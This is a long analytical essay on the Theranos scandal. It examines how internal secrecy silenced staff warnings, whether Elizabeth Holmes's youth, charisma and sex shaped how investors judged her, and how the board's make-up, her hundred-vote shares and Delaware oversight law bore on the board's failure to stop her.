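Moore had complained that the engineers and the chemists each tested their own part of the early device and nobody tested the whole. Justin Maxwell, who designed software for the Edison, objected to the way the company kept information inside departments, and to its surveillance and frequent firings. In his resignation letter, he recommended management books to Holmes and called the problem a "cultural disease". The same divisions later helped her in court. Theranos had been organized so that few people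 saw much of the operation, and Wade could therefore tell jurors that Cheung had seen only a small part of it and that Gangakhedkar had worked on the wrong side of it.

Cheung signed a nondisclosure agreement when she left. In June 2015, Theranos suspected her of talking to Carreyrou. A human resources manager tried twice to reach her, and the company then sent a letter threatening to sue. It also threatened Tyler Shultz, whose parents ran up large legal bills defending him. Cheung and Shultz both talked to Carreyrou anyway, but people with less money or family support might well have stopped.

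Holmes told Arriola to think about whether she belonged at Theranos, Moore's boss told him to go elsewhere, and years later Balwani gave Cheung the same choice. All three left, so the company lost the people who had noticed the faults, and their successors had to discover the faults again.

Balwani oversaw the laboratory, though his background was in software. After Rosendorff left, Theranos turned to directors who had much less contact with the work. Sunil Dhawan, Balwani's dermatologist, signed validation reports before a federal inspection though he had never seen an Edison run an assay, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Sunil Dhawan*. Lynette Sawyer worked off site and was unhappy with how little the company told her. Theranos had a qualified director on paper throughout, but these two were in no position to discover what Rosendorff had.

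These barriers all fit the deception view best, though a company can be secretive for honest reasons. Protecting trade secrets might justify keeping chemists away from an engineering design, but not keeping quality-control data from the laboratory director.

### What outside praise did to the warnings

Praise for Holmes did little to stop staff noticing problems with the tests. Even Cheung, who had joined because she admired Holmes, could see them in the readings. There is also little sign that Holmes's reputation frightened staff into silence, although McGinn's choice of cases would leave out anyone it did. His witnesses mostly describe fear of a manager. The one clear effect of status at this stage was that Cheung left it to Tyler Shultz to raise concerns with Holmes, partly because his family knew her.

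The answers that staff received also suggest reasons other than deference to the company's prominent supporters. Holmes cited demand from drug companies to Arriola and her promise to customers to Gangakhedkar. Balwani cited Cheung's lack of qualifications. Neither of them, in these accounts, cited Kissinger's or Mattis's faith in the technology. McGinn puts more weight on the company's need for money and on a launch date that Holmes had set too early. The finances support his view, since by November 2013 Theranos had less than two months' cash left.

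Prestige mattered most outside the laboratory. Employees whom Holmes and Balwani had rebuffed needed someone with power over both executives, and the board was the obvious place to go. Tyler could get a hearing from one director, but that director was Holmes's greatest admirer, and most of the others had come to Theranos through him.

Praise may still have made Holmes quicker to dismiss bad news, as Park and colleagues' survey of flattered chief executives would suggest, but the timing makes it unlikely to have been the main cause. She brushed off Arriola before she was famous, and in 2016, when the press was hostile and regulators were pressing her for answers, she was still offering Das other explanations for the Edison's results.

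## Whether youth, charisma and sex changed how she was judged

Holmes easily won over eminent people outside the laboratory, and a common explanation is that they indulged her because she was young, charming and a woman in a field that wanted a female star. Carreyrou holds a moderate version of this view. In the Stanford talk that Waikar reported, he said there was "a yearning to see a female entrepreneur break out", and that Holmes, as a young and conventionally attractive woman, could charm many of her older backers. Rosenfield (2022), a columnist for the online magazine UnHerd, goes further and calls her "too good to verify".

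If that is right, a middle-aged man with the same machine and the same evasive answers would have been judged more harshly. Nobody can run that comparison, but researchers have tested parts of the claim on other founders.

### The teenage founder

Listening to Holmes made Channing Robertson think of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, who both started their companies at around her age. But people remember only the young founders who succeeded. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) avoids this bias by using administrative records on American firms, their workers and their owners. The founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand new companies were 45.0 years old on average when they started, and the average was similar in high-technology sectors.

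That average alone doesn't show that a 45-year-old has better odds than a 19-year-old, because it also depends on how many people start companies at each age. But founders overall averaged about 42 in the same data, so the most successful ones were slightly older than the rest. Azoulay and colleagues point out that many investors believe the opposite. So anyone who took Holmes's age as a good sign was making a common mistake, one that would also have helped a 19-year-old man.

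Her age also counted against her at least once. Carreyrou said that when the early directors considered replacing her over the exaggerated revenue projections, they decided that the company "needed to be led by an adult". She talked them into keeping her, which is better evidence that she was persuasive than that people were generally lenient with the young.

### Charisma and the people it sways

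The organizational psychologist John Antonakis and his colleagues define charisma as signalling that appeals to values, uses symbols and carries emotion. This definition depends on what a speaker does. People often call a leader charismatic because others followed, and charisma in that sense can't explain why they followed. Researchers can measure charismatic signalling by counting features of a speech such as metaphors, stories, contrasts and statements of moral conviction, and by rating the speaker's voice and gestures. Holmes's statements that people have a basic human right to information about their own bodies are a good example of moral conviction.

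There is less evidence that such signals bring in money. *On the Discursive Construction of Social Entrepreneurship in Pitch Situations* cites Allison and colleagues, who found that describing a venture as a personal dream helped with inexperienced, first-time funders. The families who bought Theranos shares in 2014 were not new to investing, but most were new to laboratory testing, so the finding fits them only loosely.

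*Entrepreneurial Passion and Venture Capitalists' Willingness to Invest* suggests why a good story should matter most at the start. Young companies can't yet prove that their idea works, so a founder who has thought hard about the business can gain a lot by explaining it to investors coherently and in detail. This fits Holmes in 2004. By 2014 Theranos was eleven years old and testing patients, so investors could have asked for results instead of a story.

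*Elizabeth Holmes' baritone was mocked for years* (Witman, 2026) discusses her deep voice and describes a 2013 study of 792 male chief executives of public companies. For the median executive, a voice about 22 hertz lower was associated with a company roughly $440 million larger and about $187,000 more in annual pay. This is only a correlation, and the study included no women. A 2012 experiment that included both sexes is more relevant. Researchers recorded men and women saying "I urge you to vote for me this November", made a higher and a lower version of each recording, and asked people to choose between the two. Listeners tended to pick the lower voice for both male and female candidates. But they had only the recordings to judge by, while Holmes's investors had a binder and several hours with her.

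Witman notes that Holmes speaks in a noticeably higher register throughout the 2026 documentary *You Can See Everything*. This is consistent with her having lowered her voice at Theranos, but doesn't prove it.

The best testimony to her charisma comes from Tyler Shultz, who had little reason to flatter her. He told CBS that she "completely commanded a room", even one full of generals and senators, according to Lin (2026), in *Theranos whistleblower barely recognizes Elizabeth Holmes in new documentary*. Her way of talking still worked when she was 39 and a convicted felon. In the film she lays out the parts of a device on a kitchen table and says it could run hundreds of tests if Theranos had developed the chemistry. Shultz says this was a later machine that the company never finished. The film's co-director, Nathan Fielder, did not press her on what the Edison did, and the two ended up debating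 what she had meant by "could".

### How Holmes thought she had to appear

Holmes described how she wanted to come across in a handwritten page that her lawyers put in evidence in 2021. Lake discussed the page in *Elizabeth Holmes’ handwritten note* in September 2026. Holmes planned a day that began at 4 a.m. with "rise & thank God". Below the schedule she wrote "ALL ABOUT BUSINESS" and statements about herself, including "I am not impulsive", "I do not react" and "I show no excitement".

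Lake describes the page as a note from Holmes to herself, while press reports of her testimony attributed the rules to Balwani. Both may be right if she was writing down what he demanded. The page is therefore good evidence of the manner she was trying to learn, though it may not reflect her own ideas.

The manner was restrained, and if charisma carries emotion, she was trying to remove some of hers. The page also doesn't fit well with the idea of a young woman setting out to charm older men. Her best-known model was a man, Steve Jobs, whose black turtleneck she copied. The effort seems to have worked on Henry Kissinger, who told *Fortune* in 2014, "There is no performance associated with her." Sen reprints the quote, along with his remark that he had seen no sign that she was interested in financial gain.

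Holmes encouraged the impression that she lived simply. She told CNN in 2014 that being a billionaire "hasn't changed my life at all", and the *New Yorker* described her that year as living in a two-bedroom flat in Palo Alto with little time for friends or dating. Lin reports that, according to Tyler Shultz, she was living in a mansion in Atherton with Balwani. If so, readers who admired her simple life were responding to a falsehood, and the episode is evidence of deception as much as of charisma.

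It is still disputed how deliberately Holmes created her public persona. In 2023 the *New York Times* quoted her as saying that the actors who portrayed her were "playing a character I created". In the documentary, she denies saying this and insists she said the actors created the character.

### Women who ask investors for money

If Holmes's sex helped her, she was unusual. Kanze, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *We Ask Men to Win and Women Not to Lose*, studied 189 startups that competed at TechCrunch Disrupt in New York between 2010 and 2016. Each had six minutes to pitch and six to answer investors' questions. They transcribed all 1,857 questions, and coders who did not know the sex of the founder or the investor sorted them into two main kinds. "Promotion" questions are about gains, such as how the company will acquire customers, and "prevention" questions are about avoiding losses,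 such as whether it is breaking even.

Fortune (2017) reported that about two thirds of investors' questions to male founders were about gains, while about two thirds of those to female founders were about losses. Male and female investors showed the same pattern. Startups asked mostly about gains raised an average of $16.8 million over their lifetimes, compared with $2.3 million for the others, and each additional question about losses was associated with $3.8 million less in funding.

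Those sums are easy to overinterpret because only 23 of the startups had women founders, and a few minutes on a stage can hardly have cost a company millions of dollars by themselves. The questions more probably reflected doubts that these founders met everywhere. The researchers checked that the type of question was not related to a startup's quality score, but the score is a rough measure.

They also ran an experiment in which angel investors and people recruited online divided $400,000 among startups. Harvard Kennedy School's *We Ask Men to Win and Women Not to Lose*, a summary of the research, reports that founders got more money if they answered a question about losses by talking about gains. That is useful advice for an honest founder who is often asked about losses, but at a company that tests blood, the questions about what could go wrong are the important ones. An investor who asks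 how often a test is wrong and is told how many lives it will save has learned nothing about its accuracy. Holmes said her pitches described what Theranos could achieve in the years ahead.

Brooks, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men*, analysed videos of 90 pitches from three competitions and found that men's odds of winning were about 1.6 times women's. They then showed 521 people two pitch videos that did not show the founders, one with a man's voice and one with a woman's. They assigned the voices to the scripts at random, and participants earned money for picking the better venture. Of the 521, 356 chose the venture pitched in a man's voice.

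A third study added photographs of more and less attractive founders. Participants rated how likely they were to invest, from 1 to 7:

| Photograph shown with the pitch | Man's voice | Woman's voice |
|---|---|---|
| More attractive founder | 5.21 | 4.14 |
| Less attractive founder | 4.59 | 4.35 |

Good looks helped the men but made no significant difference for the women, which suggests that Holmes's appearance did not help her raise money. Participants also rated the pitch as more logical and more "fact based" when a man gave it, although the words were identical. But both experiments used veterinary technology, and women might do better with a product that people associate with women. The particular voices used may also have affected the results.

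Other large experiments have not found the same bias. The finance researchers Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev sent about 80,000 emails pitching invented startups to some 28,000 investors, and varied the founder's name. Emails under women's names drew interested replies about 9% more often than identical ones under men's names. The study covered only this first contact, when a reply doesn't commit an investor to anything. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, reports an experiment in which AI callers with male and female voices were about equally persuasive when they discussed politics with 4,300 American adults. The experiment tested political persuasion, not investment decisions, but it gives some reason to doubt that a male voice is always an advantage.

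An investor's sex may also affect how a woman founder is judged. In Snellman and Solal's (2020) study of 2,136 American startups with venture capital, women founders whose first-round investor was a woman were half as likely to raise more money as those whose investor was a man. All-male teams showed no such difference. The researchers suggest that later investors may see a woman's support for another woman as diversity activism rather than a sign of quality. That doubt would not have applied to Holmes's first supporters, since Tim Draper, Donald Lucas and Larry Ellison were all men.

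### Holmes as the exception

These studies describe averages, so Holmes may still have benefited from being a woman. Few women led valuable technology companies, so one who did was more newsworthy. Rosenfield thinks the press was so eager to see a young woman break into a male field that it stopped asking questions. She cites *Inc.*, which assured readers that Holmes was "no impostor", and a 2015 *Glamour* profile that attributed criticism of her to her being a disruptor. In 2018 *Glamour* added an editor's note saying that the SEC had found her statements false.

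Holmes's sex plainly mattered when *Glamour* honoured her as one of its women of the year, but the ceremony took place in November 2015, after Carreyrou's first report and long after the investors had paid. Earlier coverage could have influenced them, and some of it reached them directly because Theranos put press articles in its binder. If journalists in 2013 and 2014 were gentler with Holmes because they wanted a woman to succeed, her sex would have helped her with investors who never considered it. This is plausible, but Roger Parloff, who examined his own mistakes at length, blamed them on her evasions, his lack of expertise and his failure to press her.

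Silicon Valley has indulged young men too. VentureBeat's *The therapy and diagnosis of founder sexism in Silicon Valley* (2021) describes Airy Labs, an education company whose young founder, Andrew Hsu, had a Thiel Fellowship and was much admired. It closed just over a year after launch, amid allegations of bad behaviour by Hsu and his family. Rosenfield herself mentions that Jobs got through the first iPhone presentation with faulty prototypes by swapping handsets before one could crash. Holmes was reportedly obsessed with the story.

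One case is not enough to separate the effects of Holmes's youth, sex and charisma. She was also well connected and willing to mislead people, and there was no otherwise identical company run by a 50-year-old man for comparison. Even the people she persuaded may not know which of these things persuaded them.

Plank (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes Is Literally Just a Man*, accepts that Holmes deserved to be held accountable, but doubts that anyone would find a man who did the same things nearly as interesting, and suggests that he might have got away with it. Balwani was convicted on more counts than Holmes and received a longer sentence, which is evidence against the idea that the courts punished her for being a woman. But few people could name him, which supports Plank's point about fascination.

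### The old men who say they trusted her

Tart (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes and the Absolutely Rotten, No Good, Extremely All Male Board*, objects to the popular story that a young blonde woman charmed elderly statesmen, because it recasts rich and sophisticated men as "hapless rubes". Tart doesn't excuse Holmes, who she says lied, but objects that the story excuses everyone else.

*Physical attractiveness, same-sex stimuli, and male venture capitalists' financial risk-taking* (Bahlmann, 2024) gives some support to the idea that Holmes's sex affected the judgment of the older men around her. It cites research showing that the presence or image of someone of the opposite sex can affect people's financial risk-taking and their tolerance of ethically ambiguous behaviour. But it also cites four experiments in which attractive men affected the risks that other men took, so the effect would not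 be limited to a woman among old men.

The evidence from Theranos is mixed. Kissinger tried to find Holmes dates, which he might not have done for a male chief executive, and Lucas treated her like a granddaughter. But Lucas had also mentored the young Ellison, so his support for founders was not limited to young women. The directors explained their support by citing her motives, her intellect and what quick blood tests could do for the wounded, though a man is unlikely to volunteer in a deposition that he was infatuated.

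Tart's objection holds even if some directors were charmed by Holmes, because directors must check on the chief executive whether or not they like her. Mattis was as impressed as anyone, but he had still proposed comparing the device with the military's existing equipment. The story also leaves out the women involved in the DeVos family's $100 million investment. Lisa Peterson investigated Theranos for the family, and Cheri DeVos took part in the visit.

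### Why the same charm failed with specialists

Two women, Phyllis Gardner and Constance Cullen, and one man, Shane Weber, knew drug development or laboratory methods, and none of them endorsed what Holmes showed them. In these cases at least, expertise seems to have mattered more than the listener's sex.

A founder's manner can make listeners more willing to believe claims they cannot judge. A specialist usually has a particular question, such as how much antibiotic a patch can deliver, and can recognize an answer that avoids it. A general might take the same confident answer as a sign of vision.

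Expertise did not always keep people from being won over by Holmes. Robertson, a chemical engineer, became her first champion, though he was partly judging the real talent he had seen in her as a student. Weber and Cullen also had no place in a deal to lose, so their training may not fully explain why they resisted her.

### The women who came after her

Julia Cheek runs EverlyWell, which sells home health tests and does not build its own testing devices. People still compared her to Holmes, and colleagues and advisers suggested she dye her blonde hair another colour, Fortune (2019) reported. The FBI's raid on uBiome, another medical-testing startup led by a woman, made the situation worse. A male founder would probably not have been advised to change his hair because of Theranos.

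Women in the field told the reporter Erin Griffith much the same. She said in Marketplace's *The legacy of the Theranos debacle weighs especially heavy on women in biotech* (2021) that comparisons to Holmes slowed or stopped as a company grew and had results to show. The harm therefore fell mostly on new founders, because investors have little except the person to judge at that stage. Griffith also saw a contradiction, because women in effect had to show the same bravado as Holmes to get funding, while Holmes was the best-known woman who had done so.

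Theranos also made business harder for men in blood testing. Daniel Levner, who co-founded Sight Diagnostics, said in The Star's *Bloodtest startups emerge from controversy* (2019) that many investors at first would not fund a rival to the youngest self-made female billionaire. When news broke that Theranos's technology might not work, they became wary of any blood business. After Carreyrou's book came out in 2018, Levner said, it became clear that the problems were particular to Theranos. His company raised $28 million after promising one good test instead of hundreds, according to BloombergQuint's *Blood-Test Startups Try to Crawl Out From the Shadow of Elizabeth Holmes*. Diagnostics entrepreneurs on a conference panel in 2021 still said that Holmes's legacy had made their jobs harder (Schnuer, 2021).

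*Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Lyu, 2022) found that venture capital firms made fewer and smaller investments in new startups after a fraudulent one had cheated them. That could explain some of the caution, though most of Theranos's late money came from rich families, not venture firms. *Financing the Next VC-Backed Startup* compared women with the men who co-founded the same company. After a failure, the women were 22.5% less likely to found another company with venture capital. Those who did raised less than the men, and the study found no difference in founder quality that would explain the gap. Investors' experiences with one woman's startup also affected how they treated other women founders. If that holds in diagnostics, Holmes's failure would have hurt other women more than a man's would have hurt other men, but nobody has isolated the effect of Theranos.

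Overall funding figures are too coarse to show whether sex affected how investors judged founders. Companies led by women received 2.8% of venture capital in 2019 and 2.3% in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE (2023), while Kanze and colleagues put the share at 2% in 2016. Blood-testing startups raised more than $200 million in the twelve months to September 2021 (Fortune, 2021), so the field as a whole had recovered. Dena Marrinucci co-founded Truvian in September 2015, the month before Carreyrou's first report, to run quick tests on a small sample with a tabletop device. The company was still working on the machine nine years later, according to Kayser (2025) in *Blood, Sweat and Tears*. None of these figures include women whom investors turned away at the first meeting.

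## Whether a different board could have stopped it

Theranos's directors had powers that no investor or journalist had. Under Delaware law, which governed the company, each director could inspect its records, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive. People usually blame the directors' inaction on their ignorance of blood tests, but they may also have had the wrong information, or too little power to act on the right information. The company's first board had no laboratory specialist either, yet it came close to removing Holmes.

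### The directors who almost removed her

Late in 2006 the chief financial officer learned that the demonstrations he had been taking investors to see were partly fake. The blood flowing through the cartridge was real, but the result on the screen was a recording from one of the times the device had worked. Carreyrou writes in *Bad Blood* that when the finance chief told Holmes they had to stop, she fired him. His firing left Theranos's directors without the officer a board normally relies on for a view of the company that doesn't come from its chief executive.

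Avie Tevanian, who had led the software team behind Apple's Mac OS X, served on the Theranos board. He told ABC News that Holmes would prick her finger, put the blood in the machine and sometimes announce that some part no longer worked (Dunn, Thompson and colleagues, 2019, *Ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes says 'I don't know' 600-plus times*). He expected that from an unfinished product, "but the problem was, it never got any better." He questioned her about the product and the company's direction, and she began to ignore him. Then Donald Lucas, the chairman, asked him to resign, and he left around the end of 2007.

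Tevanian's expertise was in software, and he spotted the problem just by watching several demonstrations and noticing that the latest was no better than the first. Any later director could have done the same.

In 2008 the head of sales, Todd Surdey, and the company's lawyer, Michael Esquivel, told the board that Holmes's revenue projections were exaggerated. Four directors agreed to remove her and have one of them, Tom Brodeen, run Theranos until they found a permanent replacement. They called Holmes in to tell her, but over the next two hours she changed their minds. By Carreyrou's account, she admitted that there were problems with her management and promised to be more open. Brodeen was retired, knew nothing about the field and did not much want the job, so he stayed neutral while she won back the other three. She fired Surdey and Esquivel soon afterwards.

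Those four directors had good information and believed they had the power to act. They gave way for reasons that laboratory expertise would not have fixed: they liked Holmes, had no replacement who wanted the job, and accepted a promise of openness without a way to check it.

### Who sat on the board in 2015

Holmes rebuilt the board between about 2011 and 2013, after George Shultz joined. In *Transcript* (Ritholtz, 2018), a podcast interview, Carreyrou called this "an exercise in reputational laundering". There were twelve directors when his first report appeared in October 2015:

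| Director | Background | What they were well placed to question |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Holmes | Founder, chief executive and chair | Nothing independently |
| Sunny Balwani | President and chief operating officer | Nothing independently |
| George Shultz | Former secretary of state; once a director of the drug company Gilead Sciences | How a medical company proves its claims |
| Henry Kissinger | Former secretary of state | Little that bore on a laboratory |
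| William Perry | Former secretary of defense; a mathematician by training | The statistics of quality control |
| Sam Nunn | Former senator and lawyer | Contracts and legal risks |
| Bill Frist | Former senator and heart-transplant surgeon | What doctors do with a wrong result |
| Gary Roughead | Retired admiral | Whether the Navy used the device |
| James Mattis | Retired Marine general | Whether soldiers used it |
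| Richard Kovacevich | Former head of Wells Fargo | Revenue, cash and forecasts |
| Riley Bechtel | Chairman of the engineering company Bechtel | Whether a large project was ready to launch |
| William Foege | Epidemiologist, former head of the Centers for Disease Control | How often a test misses a disease |

Reingold (2015), in *Theranos' board*, pointed out that nobody on it had formal accounting expertise or was running another company at the time, and that six former officials without medical or technical experience had an average age of 80. (She also thought it lacked legal expertise, although Nunn had been a partner in a large law firm.)

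None of the twelve directors had run a clinical laboratory, which was a real gap. But Foege, an epidemiologist, would not have needed laboratory training to see what was wrong with a syphilis test that missed 35 of every 100 cases, the rate Tyler Shultz found in one run of his experiment. Kovacevich, a banker, could have seen that a company with no revenue was not living on its contracts. Nothing made public shows that anyone showed Foege the syphilis figures, or showed Kovacevich Holmes's letter to investors beside the company's accounts, so even the limited expertise the board had seems to have gone unused.

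Two directors came across warning signs themselves. Tyler testified that when his grandfather went for a Theranos test, staff drew blood from his arm with a needle, and there was always "some excuse" for why he needed it when everyone else had a finger prick. Mattis had heard of official doubts before he joined the board in July 2013. According to Fortune, a regulatory expert at the Department of Defense had contacted the FDA about Theranos, and Holmes asked Mattis to help get the information "corrected". He forwarded her request to military officials the same day, saying that the matter looked straightforward and that a year had passed without the device being deployed.

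*Governance at Theranos (A)*, a teaching case from the business school IMD (Narasimhan and Bajpai, 2025), is subtitled "A blindsided board". That description fits most of the directors, who saw only what Holmes showed them. It fits Shultz less well, because he had blood drawn from his own arm with a needle and then heard from his grandson what was wrong.

### A hundred votes a share

At Stanford in 2018, Carreyrou said that Holmes survived an attempt to remove her and then multiplied the votes on her shares until she held 99% of the total (Waikar, 2018). The change in votes came more than five years after the attempt, though his account makes it sound like a quick response.

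In December 2013, Holmes asked shareholders to approve two classes of common stock. Class A would carry one vote per share and Class B a hundred, and Holmes would exchange all her Class A shares for Class B. Employees who received shares under a new stock plan would have to appoint her as their proxy, so she would cast their votes as well. Her memo is part of *Theranos Stockholder Consents for your Signature by this Wednesday 12/18/13* (Balwani, 2013), an email chain that became a trial exhibit.

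A simplified company shows what such a change does. A founder owns 520 of its 1,000 shares. The company then sells 100 new shares to investors, and a vote follows in which everyone else opposes the founder:

| Voting rule | Founder's votes | Everyone else's votes | Founder's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote a share, before the sale | 520 | 480 | 52% |
| One vote a share, after the sale | 520 | 580 | 47% |
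| A hundred votes for each of the founder's shares, after the sale | 52,000 | 580 | 98.9% |

With ordinary shares, the founder loses control once the company raises enough money. With Class B shares, she could sell 509 of her 520 shares to buyers who get one vote per share, and the 11 she kept, at 100 votes each, would still outvote everybody else by 1,100 to 1,089.

When *Forbes* questioned the change in 2015, Theranos replied that Holmes had not taken control from anyone because she already owned a controlling stake. MedCity News' *Did Elizabeth Holmes take away too much power from Theranos shareholders?* printed the reply, which was accurate but incomplete. The memo does describe her as owning most of the stock, but Theranos was about to sell many new shares, and Class B ensured that she could never lose her majority that way. The SEC's complaint (2018) says the Class B shares gave her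 "almost complete voting control".

Shareholders agreed to this on poor information. According to the memo they received, Theranos was the only certified national laboratory that could run any of its tests "from a few tiny droplets of blood". The SEC found that it never ran more than about 70 of the more than 200 tests on its menu that way, and that it ran most of those on modified commercial analyzers. Alan Eisenman, the Houston investor, asked that week for financial information before buying more shares. Theranos replied that it had "not circulated financials as part of this transaction".

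The accountant Wayne Guay blames this share structure for the whole affair. In Knowledge at Wharton, he says Holmes lacked the track record to deserve complete control, and he suggests that founders' extra votes should expire once a company has grown. Theranos instead created them in its tenth year. James Angel, a finance professor interviewed alongside him, is less sure. He points out that Ford, where the founding family has long held extra votes, got through the recession of 2008 while General Motors went bankrupt. He adds that most small shareholders have no real influence anyway. Such structures have also become common. The New York Stock Exchange banned them in 1940 and allowed them again in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The SEC lowers the boom on Theranos* (2018), and the app company Snap sold shares with no votes in 2017.

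Guay's argument is incomplete because nothing suggests that the later directors ever tried to overrule Holmes and lost. Shultz and Roughead testified that they had not even asked her whether the technology worked. Her votes would have mattered only if somebody had challenged her, though directors who know they can't win may be less willing to try.

Under Delaware law, shareholders who hold a majority of the votes, as Holmes did, can usually remove directors at any time, without giving a reason or holding a meeting. If the ten outside directors had voted to dismiss her, she could have removed all ten in writing the same day, and their replacements could have reinstated her. Charles Elson, a governance specialist at the University of Delaware, told *Forbes* that a chief executive with such shares can replace the board before it fires her.

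### What Delaware law asked of them

Directors owe a Delaware company two main duties, even if one shareholder controls it. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests above their own and to act in good faith. Theranos's slides about its board's work covered the duty of loyalty and listed disclosing confidential information to outsiders among the things a director may not do.

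Directors' duty to watch for trouble comes from a 1996 case, *Caremark*. Shareholders of a health-care company had sued its directors after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. The judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court said in *Stone v. Ritter* that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore what comes through it. Either counts as bad faith and therefore as disloyalty. Delaware companies may excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

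The case closest to Theranos is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, from June 2019. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that its managers kept the board informed about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because food safety was the company's most important risk and the directors had to try to monitor it themselves. The court let the lawsuit go ahead but did not find anyone liable.

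Test accuracy was as central to Theranos as food safety was to Blue Bell, so by the reasoning applied to Blue Bell, a laboratory certificate and cheerful briefings from Holmes would not have counted as monitoring. A proper system could have been modest, such as a monthly page from the laboratory director to two or three outside directors, showing how many quality-control checks had failed, which machines had run patients' samples and how many doctors had complained. By Erika Cheung's account, one in four checks on the Edison was failing, so the first page would have prompted a dispute. Levine describes a similar system at a home health-care company where he was lead director. Three directors with health-care experience formed a committee on the quality of patients' outcomes, after colleagues objected to the time and cost.

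*Marchand* came nine months after Theranos dissolved, but it applied a duty that had existed since before Holmes founded the company. A court probably would not have held all her directors liable. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a director whom Holmes had deceived would have had a good defense on anything the board papers misstated. His defense would have been weaker if nobody had asked for a report on the tests' accuracy. Shultz was the most exposed, because two employees had warned him in person. No judge ever ruled on the question, because the Delaware lawsuit that named some of the directors was settled, and plaintiffs very seldom win cases of this kind.

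### Counsellors, a lawyer and new advisers

Two weeks after the *Wall Street Journal* published Carreyrou's first report, Theranos announced that it had cut its board from twelve directors to five. The remaining directors were Holmes, Balwani, Bechtel, Mattis and David Boies, the company's outside lawyer. Frist, Foege, Kissinger, Shultz and several others became "counselors", who could advise but not vote, and a new four-person medical board would also advise the company. Kokalitcheva (2015) reported in *Theranos restructures board amid questions about its technology* that the company dated the change to July, well before the bad publicity. Yet on 15 October a Theranos spokesperson answered Reingold's criticism by saying that the board included an epidemiologist and a nationally recognized physician, neither of whom was still a director by then if the July date is right.

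This was an odd response to complaints about a lack of medical expertise, because it removed both doctors from the board. Two of the five remaining directors were the executives under suspicion. Holmes said the new arrangement "codifies the way we have been running the business for a number of years", in effect saying that the statesmen had been advisers all along. The new board declared that it stood "wholeheartedly" behind the company's management.

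Boies had the most awkward position. He had beaten Richard Fuisz, a former neighbour of the Holmes family, in a patent case for Theranos, and his firm took its fee in shares worth almost $5 million. In June 2015 he led the company's side in a five-hour meeting at the *Journal*. According to Carreyrou's interview with Ritholtz, Theranos's representatives refused to say whether it used other companies' machines, calling this a trade secret. Letters threatening a lawsuit followed. Techdirt's *Theranos's Insane Campaign To Punish Whistleblower* (2016) reports that his firm also threatened legal action against the widow of the biochemist Ian Gibbons for talking to a reporter.

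Boies was both Theranos's lawyer, who had to defend it against accusations, and a director, who had to find out whether they were true. His firm also owned shares that would lose value if they were. Carreyrou calls this a huge conflict of interest. Lawyers do sometimes join their clients' boards, and a shareholder has good reason to want a company's problems fixed. But Boies had heard the central question put more directly than any other outside director had, and he had spent that summer helping Theranos avoid answering it.

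In April 2016 Theranos announced a larger scientific and medical advisory board, which included specialists in laboratory medicine. When Balwani left that May, the company appointed Fabrizio Bonanni, a former executive of the drug company Amgen, as a director and brought back Foege and Kovacevich. Daniel Warmenhoven, the former head of the data-storage company NetApp, replaced Bechtel in December. By the end of 2016 Theranos had much of the expertise that critics had called for, but Holmes still had a hundred votes a share. She kept them until March 2018, when her settlement with the SEC required her to convert her shares to ordinary stock.

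### Whether experts would have helped

Foege's example suggests that appointing experts might not have been enough. In July 2016, after Theranos had voided tens of thousands of results and regulators had moved to ban Holmes from running a laboratory, he published an article explaining why he still supported the company. Fortune (2016) quotes him calling "the very foundation of Theranos' inventions" and the company's hundreds of patents "incredible". A patent shows that an examiner accepted an idea as new, not that a machine measures potassium correctly, as a former head of the Centers for Disease Control surely knew.

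Research on listed companies gives the usual advice some support. Beasley's *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud* (1996) compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 that had not. The companies without fraud had a larger proportion of outside directors, but having an audit committee made no significant difference. Agrawal and Chadha's *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005) compared 159 companies that had restated their earnings with 159 similar ones that had not. Board independence was unrelated to restatements, which were less common where an independent director had financial expertise and more common where the chief executive belonged to the founding family. Wang, Xie and Zhu's *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (2015) found less earnings manipulation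 where independent directors with industry experience sat on the audit committee.

These are correlations, and a chief executive with nothing to hide may be more willing to appoint an expert. The studies also cover published accounts, which an outside auditor has already checked, whereas Theranos was a private company whose most serious hidden problems were in its laboratory. Still, Agrawal and Chadha's result fits this case quite well. Ten of the twelve Theranos directors were outsiders, and that did no good. An independent specialist in laboratory medicine might have helped, if they had seen the laboratory's own data.

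Even then, the specialist would have had to act on it. In 2019 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue the directors of Clovis Oncology, a drug company, for allegedly ignoring signs that it was overstating the results of a cancer trial. The judge treated the directors' expertise as a reason to infer that they had understood the warnings. Expert directors can therefore understand a problem and still fail, as the four men did in 2008.

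### What directors without the votes could have done

A better board could have made it much harder for Holmes to raise money and sell tests while the problems stayed hidden, but it could not have kept her out of her job for long against her will.

The simplest step was an independent comparison. Kevin Hunter, Walgreens's consultant, had proposed testing 50 patients' blood at both Theranos and Stanford Hospital. Outside directors could have asked for the same test before the September 2013 launch, and had people who did not work for Holmes collect the samples and hold the hospital's results. If one Theranos result in ten had been badly wrong, the chance of all 50 looking fine would have been about 0.5%. Holmes could have refused, but the directors would have learned something from her refusal that they had not learned from presentations.

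They also had formal power on one occasion. According to Holmes's memo, a special committee of directors independent of her unanimously approved the new voting shares on the advice of leading law firms. (One shareholder told *Forbes* that the vote can't have been unanimous because he never consented, but the memo describes only the committee's and the board's approval as unanimous.) That December the company was short of cash and wanted to close its share sales by year's end. Independent directors could have withheld their approval until they saw the comparison. Holmes might have replaced them, since she already owned most of the stock, but she would have had to explain this to investors whose money she needed within weeks.

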